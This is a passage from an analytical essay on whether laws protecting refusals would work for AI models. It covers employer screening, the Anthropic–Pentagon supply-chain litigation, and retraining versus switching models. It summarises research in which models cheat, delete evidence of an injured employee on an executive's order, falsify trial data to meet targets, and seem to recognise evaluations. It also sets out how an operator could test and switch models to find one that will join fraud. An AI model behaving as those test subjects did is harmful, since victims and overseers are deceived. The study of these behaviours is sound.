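Whether an employer should bother to screen depends on how much a refuser would cost him. Let *q* be the share of refusers among people hired without screening and *r* the share among people hired after it. *L* is the loss from each refuser, and *c* is the cost of screening per hire, including the time spent on applicants whom the employer rejects. Without screening, the expected loss per hire is *qL*. With it, the employer expects to lose *rL* and also pays *c*. Screening therefore pays when

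(*q* − *r*)*L* > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of unscreened clerks would refuse to inflate claims, and that screening cuts this to 15% and costs the clinic $1,500 per hire. If the clinic can dismiss a refuser and recruit again, she might cost it $10,000. Screening then saves an average of 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 per hire, which is less than it costs. If the clinic cannot dismiss her and loses the income from the inflated claims she would have sent, she might cost it $50,000. Screening then saves an average of $2,500 per hire, for a net gain of $1,000. Screening breaks even when a refuser costs $30,000, because the clinic has to screen 20 hires, at $1,500 each, to avoid one refuser.

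A personality test might reduce the share of refusers from 20% to roughly 15%. Suppose the correlation of 0.34 between conscientiousness and obedience in the French game show also held for billing clerks, and that both traits followed a bell curve. If the clinic hired only from the more conscientious half of its applicants, the share of refusers would fall to about 12%. If faked answers halved the correlation, the share would fall only to about 16%.

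A law against retaliation raises *L* by making dismissal expensive, though rarely impossible. If a refuser whom the clinic fires has a one-in-four chance of winning $160,000 under the False Claims Act, the clinic's expected loss rises by $40,000, from $10,000 to $50,000. By protecting refusers after they are hired, the law can therefore make it worthwhile for the clinic to screen them out beforehand.

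Screening recovers little of the clinic's loss. Before the law, refusals cost the clinic an expected $2,000 per unscreened hire. The law raises that to $10,000, and screening can lower it to $9,000 at best, including the cost of the screening itself. Even with screening, then, the law makes fraud $7,000 more expensive per hire. If the test were perfect and its price stayed the same, the clinic would pay only the $1,500 screening cost, which is less than refusals cost it before the law. How much of the law's protection an employer can undo by screening therefore depends mainly on how accurate the screening is.

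The formula assumes that the clinic gives the unlawful order. A clinic that faces larger losses from refusals might instead stop asking clerks to inflate claims, and refusers would then cost it nothing. Protection could also encourage more clerks to refuse, including some who passed the screening, which would raise both *q* and *r*.

### Has employment protection made employers more selective?

Economists have long argued over whether the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) had a similar effect. From 1992, the Act barred larger employers from discriminating against disabled people in hiring, pay or dismissal, and required them to make reasonable accommodations, such as adapted equipment. Employers may have hired fewer disabled workers despite the ban if they came to see them as costly to employ and risky to dismiss.

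Two early studies found signs of this. DeLeire's *The Wage and Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2000) estimated that the employment rate of disabled men averaged 7.2 percentage points lower after the Act passed than before. Acemoglu and Angrist's *Consequences of Employment Protection?* (2001) found that employment fell sharply among disabled men of working age and disabled women under 40. It fell more in states where workers had brought more discrimination charges under the Act, as one would expect if employers were worried about lawsuits. An earlier version of the paper reported that employers had hired fewer disabled people, but that disabled workers had left their jobs at the same rate as before.

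Later researchers questioned both the size of the effect and its cause. In *Employment of People with Disabilities Following the ADA*, Kruse and Schur (2003) found that employment fell or rose depending on how they defined disability. In *A Closer Look at the Employment Impact of the Americans with Disabilities Act*, Hotchkiss (2004) attributed the apparent decline largely to people outside the labour force who had started to describe themselves as disabled. This change would lower the measured employment rate among disabled people even if no employer had changed its hiring.

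*Disaggregating Employment Protection* (Jolls and Prescott, 2004) is the most useful reply for the billing clerk's case. It compares states by the disability laws they had before the federal Act. Some had banned discrimination without requiring accommodation, so the Act mainly added the duty to accommodate there. Jolls and Prescott concluded that this duty, rather than the risk of being sued for dismissing someone, explained the fall in employment just after the Act. They doubted that the Act had caused the later decline.

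If they are right, the ADA is weak evidence that protecting refusers would lead employers to screen them out. A rule against firing the clerk for refusing to commit fraud makes her more costly to dismiss, but it doesn't require the clinic to pay for accommodations. Disability is also often easier for employers to notice than a disposition to refuse, which makes disabled applicants easier to screen out.

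*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) compared employment across American states as their courts adopted each exception to employment at will at different times. The implied-contract exception reduced employment by 0.8% to 1.7%. The public-policy exception, which began with Petermann's case, had no reliable effect on employment or wages.

That is some evidence that protecting refusals does not make employers hire fewer people overall, but it doesn't show whether they hire different people. A clinic that hires a compliant clerk instead of a scrupulous one still employs one clerk, so the state's employment rate stays the same.

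## The Pentagon's search for a more permissive AI vendor

Unlike the clinic, a buyer that wants only lawful work can openly ask for a supplier who will do it. In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked AI vendors to accept an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused. The Pentagon then turned to other vendors and tried to exclude Anthropic from government work. Two courts have ruled on how far it could exclude the company.

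### From the directive to the exclusion

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and later received their own version, Claude Gov. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what went wrong.

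In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept the new term. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if Anthropic was the wrong one.

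On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Like a general purchasing rule, the directive covers all vendors, but it removes limits instead of setting them.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national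 defence needs.

On 26 February, Amodei wrote in a public statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and that agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the designation formal, and the department gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

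### The rival vendors

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. If OpenAI accepted every lawful use, the Pentagon had quickly found its more permissive vendor. But Judge Lin did not describe the terms of any rival's contract. She mentioned OpenAI's deal only because the government had relied on a press report of Amodei's memo to his staff. In the memo, he dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

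Amodei was describing a competitor's deal on the day he lost his own, so his judgment is poor evidence of how much protection the safety layer gave. Still, his memo suggests that OpenAI negotiated some safeguards, and OpenAI's terms may have been closer to Anthropic's than the speed of the deal implies. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors is no more reliable, because he made it while pressing Anthropic to give in.

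The dispute is more informative about how hard it is to switch vendors. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract moved to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, but the Pentagon allowed itself six months and kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was handling the talks, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Judge Lin had provisionally blocked the ban, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it.

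Premise 5 holds that operators can get compliant models at a bearable cost. That seems right for ordinary work that several models can do, but less clearly so when the vendor that refuses has the best model for the job. The government's behaviour suggests it thought Anthropic sometimes had the best model.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, dealt with the president's announcement, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older statute, section 3252. She provisionally blocked all three on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

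She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose its vendor, but she objected to everything the government did beyond making that choice. Her March order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to another provider, and her August ruling left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Anthropic's main claim was that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. It had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech. The government first argued that statements connected with a contract negotiation are not protected. Judge Lin disagreed because Anthropic had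 been arguing publicly about how the government should use advanced AI, an issue that concerns the public.

The parties disagreed most about motive. The government said it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term in silence. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, until the company refused. Judge Lin had several answers:

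- Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had cleared it for top-secret work and praised its models.
- Nobody in government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press.
- Hegseth's post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown.
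- The government now said it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Accepting the term on 27 February would therefore not have saved the company.

The timing is weaker evidence than the wording. Anthropic refused the term and published its reasons on the same day, so a penalty the next day could have been a response to either. Hegseth had also tied his 24 February threat to the contract term, and he did not ask Amodei to stop talking to reporters. But a refusal to sign does not explain why officials kept complaining about the company's publicity, or why they announced its punishment on social media before preparing the paperwork.

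### Acting as a customer and acting as a government

The government asked for the more lenient balancing test from Umbehr's case. Judge Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had used its sovereign power, not just its power to make and end contracts.

A customer can cancel a contract or decline to award one, but the government had permanently barred Anthropic from work for any federal agency, including those with no role in national security. It had also told private companies to stop doing even non-military business with Anthropic, which no ordinary customer can do. Its lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this. Judge Lin added that officials had denounced Anthropic publicly to make an example of it. This would frighten other AI companies and defence contractors, and she regarded influencing a whole industry in that way as regulation.

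The judge also applied the lenient test in case it was the correct one, and Anthropic still won. The penalties went far beyond what was needed to guard against sabotage, and the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger.

The designation also failed under Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Judge Lin read the section as covering hidden acts, not open insistence on contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new version before use. By the summer the government had dropped the claim.

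The judgment does bar agencies from dropping a vendor to carry out a retaliatory directive. After the president's announcement, eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered their staff to stop using Claude. Their lawyers called this "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional models, but Judge Lin held that the orders were unlawful because the agencies were carrying out a retaliatory directive. This limit will be hard to enforce against a more discreet buyer. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced Hegseth's ban by "quietly declining" to give contracts to companies that ignored it.

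### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Congress assigned challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing focused on how unpredictable AI models are, and that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

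Those two judges formed the majority that upheld the exclusion on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion. Bot Mutiny's news report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the opinion's reasoning and quotes it at length.

The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition requires no bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch in Claude. The majority thought this missed the point, because Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever.

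This part of the ruling reaches beyond contract terms, because if shaping a model through training can count as manipulating it, a vendor that openly trains its next model to decline some military task might be a supply chain risk on that ground alone. The court did not have to go that far, because Anthropic had also refused the contract term. The Pentagon had also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the questions as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Judge Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any penalty, that the company did not object to the use.

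The D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting regulation.

The two courts disagree less than their results suggest, because the D.C. Circuit accepted Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252 and applied a different statute. They differ on motive, even though Hegseth made the decision in both cases and Michael supplied the reasons. This is possibly because Judge Lin was also reviewing the president's ban and Hegseth's trade boycott, which are much harder to explain as purchasing decisions than an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

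### Judge Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the majority had read "manipulate" in isolation. The word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean something subversive and deceptive too. In her view, the Act was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to different threats.

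Henderson also said that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained of the same uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Her warning matters for premise 5. An ordinary operator that wants fewer limits can only look for a vendor that already offers them. But a buyer that can exclude a vendor from a whole supply chain for refusing gives every other vendor a reason to comply. Permissive models would then become easier to find partly because the buyer had punished refusal.

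On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force.

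### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government's best argument is that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful use of its product. Officials who decide how to use force answer to Congress, the courts and ultimately voters, while a vendor's managers control its usage policy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, uses this argument to defend the designation for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

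Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could also reasonably object, on practical grounds, to needing a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Even an early Lawfare analysis that called the designation unlawful acknowledged that Claude raised real concerns about the vendor's reliability.

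Anthropic's side can accept nearly all of this. The Pentagon may insist on its term and buy elsewhere if a vendor refuses, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch, but it does not follow that the vendor should lose its other customers. A vendor also knows things about its model that the buyer needs to hear. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was partly a warning that Claude would make mistakes, and a company that expects to be punished for such a warning may not give it. And if Anthropic is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, limiting the Pentagon to "lawful" uses does not always restrict it much.

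The two positions conflict mainly over the Pentagon's contractors. If the Pentagon does not trust Claude in its own systems, it has some reason to keep Claude out of the products that contractors build for it. The D.C. Circuit's majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use. Judge Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could already deal with a risky subcontractor, and she found no sign that the Pentagon had considered them. If she is right about those rules, the Pentagon could have protected its systems without labeling the company a threat.

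### When the model itself refuses

The dispute differs from the clinic's in three ways that limit what we can learn from it about a rule against retraining. First, a company rather than a model refused. Second, the company's two limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. Third, the Pentagon wanted only uses it considered lawful, which makes Anthropic more like Grimmark, who declined part of a lawful job, than like a clerk who declines to commit fraud.

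Neither court had to decide whether the law should protect a model's disposition to refuse. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, and its allies came closest to raising the question in a brief arguing that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards. Judge Lin relied on the company's public statements instead. Even if she had accepted the argument, the right would have belonged to Anthropic, and it would presumably also have protected a decision to train Claude not to refuse.

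In an earlier episode, in 2025, Claude itself refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial version of the model. That version has stricter safeguards than Claude Gov. When Anthropic learned of the refusals, it worked with the government and its business partners so that the CDC could use the model for its work. The government later cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or was unhappy with the solution. She did not record what the prompts were, or whether Anthropic retrained the model, changed the safeguards around it or supplied another version.

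The refusals were probably mistakes, since tracking diseases is the CDC's job, and few people would want a law to preserve them. But the CDC got past them without doing any retraining itself or looking for another vendor, because its supplier was willing to help and already sold two versions of its model with different limits. An operator whose model refuses for good reason could make the same request, and the vendor would decide whether to grant it.

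The episode also suggests that an operator may not be able to tell in advance which model will comply. The Pentagon could learn Anthropic's terms by asking, but the CDC's trouble was with the model's behaviour, which a contract does not reveal. A vendor that accepts an "all lawful uses" term permits those uses, but the customer still has to test whether the model will do the work.

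## Retraining a model compared with buying another one

Suppose the first clinic gives up on finding a compliant clerk and uses an AI model to prepare its Medicare claims. The manager tells the model to bill short visits as long ones, and it refuses. He could retrain the model until it complies. According to premise 4, a rule against retraining would still leave him free to use a different model, and according to premise 5, he could find one easily and cheaply enough.

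### Current limits on retraining

Whether the clinic can retrain its model depends largely on who holds the weights. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the vendor keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers. The clinic could retrain a closed model only if the vendor offered this as a service, and the vendor could reject training examples that taught fraud.

Other models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo's licence lets users run, modify, retrain and redistribute the model without a licence fee, subject to conditions and an acceptable use policy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, describes the licence as generous but not open source. Acceptable use policies usually forbid illegal uses, so a clinic that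 retrained Ergo to inflate claims would probably be in breach. But Amazon would be unlikely to find out, because the clinic could retrain it on its own computers.

In dealing with retraining, lawmakers have focused mainly on who is responsible for the altered model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on some of a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Those duties include documenting the change but do not forbid removing refusals, and few customers retrain on anything near that scale.

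A California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause disasters such as mass casualties. Anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining such a model on a very large scale would have had the same duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and even if enacted, it would not have affected a clinic that only wanted to inflate its claims.

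The hypothetical rule in premise 4 would forbid any retraining that removes refusals of unlawful orders, however small the change. The False Claims Act already makes it illegal to submit the inflated claims, and a file of training examples that bill short visits as long ones would be strong evidence that the clinic knew the claims were false. But the Act protects refusals by letting workers sue, and a model cannot sue because it is not a legal person.

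### What a retraining rule would cover

The manager has at least four options besides retraining the model he already uses.

| What the clinic does | Would the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrains the model | Yes |
| Changes the model's instructions | No, the weights stay the same |
| Moves to another version from the same vendor | Only if the vendor made it by removing refusals |
| Buys a model from another vendor | No |
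| Downloads an open-weight model | Only if the clinic then retrains it |

The third row could cause a lot of argument. Vendors usually train a model on a huge amount of text before training it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. A vendor that wanted a more permissive version could restart from the earlier stage. It could then say that it had not removed any refusals, because the early model had never learned them. A legislature would have to decide which model to compare the new version with.

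Open-weight models raise a similar problem. People who have the weights can often remove a model's refusals, and the clinic could download a copy that someone else has already altered.

A retraining rule would also leave the clinic freer than employment law does. The clinic cannot lawfully dismiss a clerk for refusing, but it could cancel its subscription because a model refused, since cancelling does not retrain the model. The manager could therefore try one model after another until one complies, without having to predict which will.

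Premise 4 is true of a rule that forbids only retraining, but that follows from the rule's wording. The National Labor Relations Act covers hiring as well as dismissal, and a legislature could write a broader rule for models too.

### Changing the instructions

Changing the model's instructions is the cheapest option and may be enough. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation applied to purchases over $1,000, and suppliers with the right certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others and took longer to deliver. When the instructions said firmly that the regulation required a certified supplier, and mentioned no fine, ten of the models chose one every time.

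The researchers then described the regulation in more neutral terms and added a note from a manager letting staff use any supplier. They tested each model at four levels of fine, and in 15 of the 48 combinations the model never chose a certified supplier. In another version, where the fine was small and unlikely and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time.

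These figures may exaggerate how willing the models were to break the law. The neutral wording announced a regulation without stating what it required, so a model could reasonably have thought the manager was allowed to make an exception. Inflating a Medicare claim is much more clearly illegal. Still, the same model could follow a rule every time under one set of instructions and hardly ever under another, and an operator can rewrite those instructions in minutes.

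Okamoto and colleagues also tried telling the models to obey the law whatever a user asked. This raised the share of certified choices by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash, averaged over nine kinds of pressure from employees when there was no fine or a small one. An operator can therefore make some models much more law-abiding with good instructions alone, but a dishonest operator can leave those instructions out.

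### Testing models before buying

If new instructions don't work, the clinic can look for another model, and it can learn far more about a model than about a job applicant. It can give the same thousand billing requests to every model on the market and count the refusals. Earlier requests don't affect a model's response unless the clinic includes them, so each request is a separate test. If a model refuses 20% of such requests in general, a test of a thousand will show a refusal rate between about 17.5% and 22.5% roughly 19 times out of 20. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the clinic needs to test only one.

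This is also cheap. The Rundown AI reports that Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens for Ergo and $3 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. A thousand requests, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would cost $3.50. The clinic would spend much more on staff time to write the requests and check the answers.

The manager also risks less by testing models than by asking applicants whether they would commit fraud, because an applicant can report him to the authorities. But the vendor of a closed model may keep records of what customers ask, and investigators could find the clinic's own test results.

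*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind that compared models directly with people. It used a dice game in which players privately see ten rolls of a die and earn more for reporting higher numbers, so they can make money by lying. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for an agent to report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned more for following the instructions. Four models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also acted as agents.

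When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. In a second game, players could hide income from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models complied with about 60% of the instructions to hide all their income. Across the two games, the human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, even though refusing cost them money.

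In another experiment, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls, much as an operator might choose a model after testing it. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

The games involved small sums, and lying about a die is not a crime. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models on a much more serious request. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional bank. An employee who had found evidence of fraud went to see the chief executive, then wrote to a colleague that he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive told the model to delete the employee's messages.

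Rivasseau ran this scenario ten times on each model. Seven models deleted messages every time, and 12 did so in at least half of their runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released before GPT-5.2, deleted messages in all ten. An OpenAI customer who wanted a compliant model could therefore have found one without changing vendors.

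In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when they have a target to meet but nobody tells them to break a rule. They gave 12 models 40 tasks, nearly half of them in healthcare and drug research. In one task, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 patients qualified. Minimax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' laboratory results as probable typing errors and overwrote them with figures that qualified.

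Li and colleagues had other models judge each run. The share of runs with deliberate violations was 0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 21.2% for GPT-5.5 and 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Eight of the remaining nine models scored between 25% and 44%.

This kind of misconduct may suit the clinic better than open compliance, because the manager could set a revenue target without mentioning inflated claims. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat more when they can give vague instructions. About 95% of players were honest when they reported their own dice rolls, but only about 15% chose full honesty when they instructed a machine using a dial that ran from accuracy to profit. Vagueness would not necessarily protect the manager, though, because the False Claims Act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge.

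### How far to trust the tests

Results vary widely between tests, even for the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the instructions to cheat at dice but never deleted the bank employee's messages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was one of the most reliable models at choosing certified suppliers, but it broke the rules in 36.2% of Li and colleagues' runs, more often than most of the other models. Results also vary by subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models did not comply with about 95% of requests about violent crime, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal help.

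The clinic could therefore learn little from a model's general reputation for refusing about how it would handle billing. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would follow the purchasing rule. They concluded that businesses should test models for this before choosing one. They were advising businesses that want to obey the law, but a dishonest business could run the same tests and pick the model with the worst score.

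A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Rivasseau ran the bank scenario again on the four models that had always refused, and asked them whether it was real. Claude Sonnet 4 said every time that it was an evaluation, and GPT-5.2 said so seven times out of ten. These models might be less scrupulous in a real bank. But the question could have made them suspect a test, as Rivasseau acknowledges, so the result does not show that they had recognised the original one.

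Li and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often models will misbehave at work. The clinic can partly make up for this by trying the model on the clinic's own claims for a week.

Vendors have since replaced all the models in these tests, and the newest ones seem to refuse more. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports that the leading models passed at least 93% of tests of whether they would resist unsafe pressure from a teammate and report misconduct. Open-weight models resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. The leading models gave in more easily when the teammate took the forbidden step himself and asked only for approval. Claude Opus 5.5 and its rivals are therefore less likely than the models in the dice game to go along with the clinic's manager, but he would still find open-weight models that gave in quite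 often.

### What it costs to switch

The formula for screening job applicants needs one more term for a model, because an operator that already uses one must also pay to replace it. Let *K* be this switching cost. Let *q* be the chance that the present model will refuse, *r* the chance that a tested replacement will, *L* the loss if a model refuses and *c* the cost of testing. Replacement pays when

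(*q* − *r*)*L* > *c* + *K*.

Suppose *q* is 0.20 and *L* is $50,000, the same values as for a clerk the clinic could not dismiss. If testing reduces *r* to 0.02, the expected gain is (0.20 − 0.02) × $50,000 = $9,000, so the clinic should replace its model only if testing and switching together cost less than that. The personality test for clerks saved only $2,500 because it was much less accurate.

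A *q* of 0.20 suits a clinic that has not yet asked its model to inflate claims. The manager's model has already refused, so *q* is close to 1 for him and the gain rises to about $49,000. He can also spread the cost over more work than one clerk could do. A chain of ten clinics might lose ten times as much from a refusal, but it would not need to spend ten times as much on testing.

*K* includes connecting the new model to the clinic's patient records and billing software and checking that it handles ordinary claims correctly. The clinic may also need a new contract, since American privacy law requires one when an outside company handles patient data on its behalf. Some cloud services, including Amazon's, make switching easier by offering models from several vendors, although a model may come with its seller's own terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

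The new model may also be worse at the work. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65.4% of the software tasks in an internal test, compared with 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo cost $1.41 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus. Over 100 tasks, a business that chose Ergo would save roughly $1,270 but have about 20 more failures. Ergo would be the better buy if each extra failure cost less than about $64 to catch and fix.

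Billing is more like routine office work than programming, and the gap nearly disappears on office work. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of professional work, Ergo scored 70.0, Opus 5.5 scored 69.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 73.3. These tests measure skill and do not show whether Ergo or Kimi would inflate claims, but they suggest that a clinic could switch from a leading closed model to an open-weight one without its ordinary billing getting much worse.

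Running the model in-house is harder to justify. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, as Cornelißen notes, and needs powerful machines. Gupta reports in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that running it in-house costs more. A small clinic would probably rent access, and whoever ran the servers might notice what the model was doing.

Compliance cost extra in Schneider and colleagues' experiments with people, but it need not with a model. A model earns no wage, and Fried (2026) reports in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that vendors are competing to sell businesses cheaper AI. Thousands of clinics can also use the same compliant model, whereas a compliant clerk can work for only one or two at a time.

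A rule against retraining makes a difference only to an operator that would rather retrain than switch, and it protects refusals best where retraining is cheap and switching is expensive. Suppose the clinic could retrain its model for $5,000 or replace it for $8,000, including testing. The rule then costs the clinic $3,000, which will hardly deter it from fraud worth $49,000. If switching would cost $60,000 because the model is deeply built into the clinic's systems, the rule does deter the fraud, because the clinic is not allowed to retrain the model and would lose money by replacing it.

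An operator may have to pay *K* more than once. Vendors of closed models regularly retire old versions, and the replacement may refuse orders that the old version followed. A customer that had relied on GPT-4.1 to follow orders like the bank executive's would have had trouble with GPT-5.2. An operator that has downloaded an open-weight model, however, can keep using it indefinitely.

### When a compliant model is hard to find

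Premise 5 is weaker for work that only the best models can do. In Amazon's test of very long software projects, the closed models Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 44.9 and 72.6, while no open-weight model scored higher than Ergo's 20.5. Anthropic and OpenAI make the three closed models, so an operator that needed one would have few alternatives if both companies trained their models to refuse. The Pentagon had a similar difficulty when it wanted to replace Claude.

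Vendors could narrow the choice further by training their models to a shared standard. Their public statements are already alike. Köbis and colleagues summed up the values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic profess in one sentence about fairness and integrity, and added it to the models' instructions as a warning. But similar statements do not guarantee similar behaviour. Without such a warning, models from all three companies cheated at dice when told to, and explicitly forbidding them to misreport the rolls reduced cheating more than appealing to general values did.

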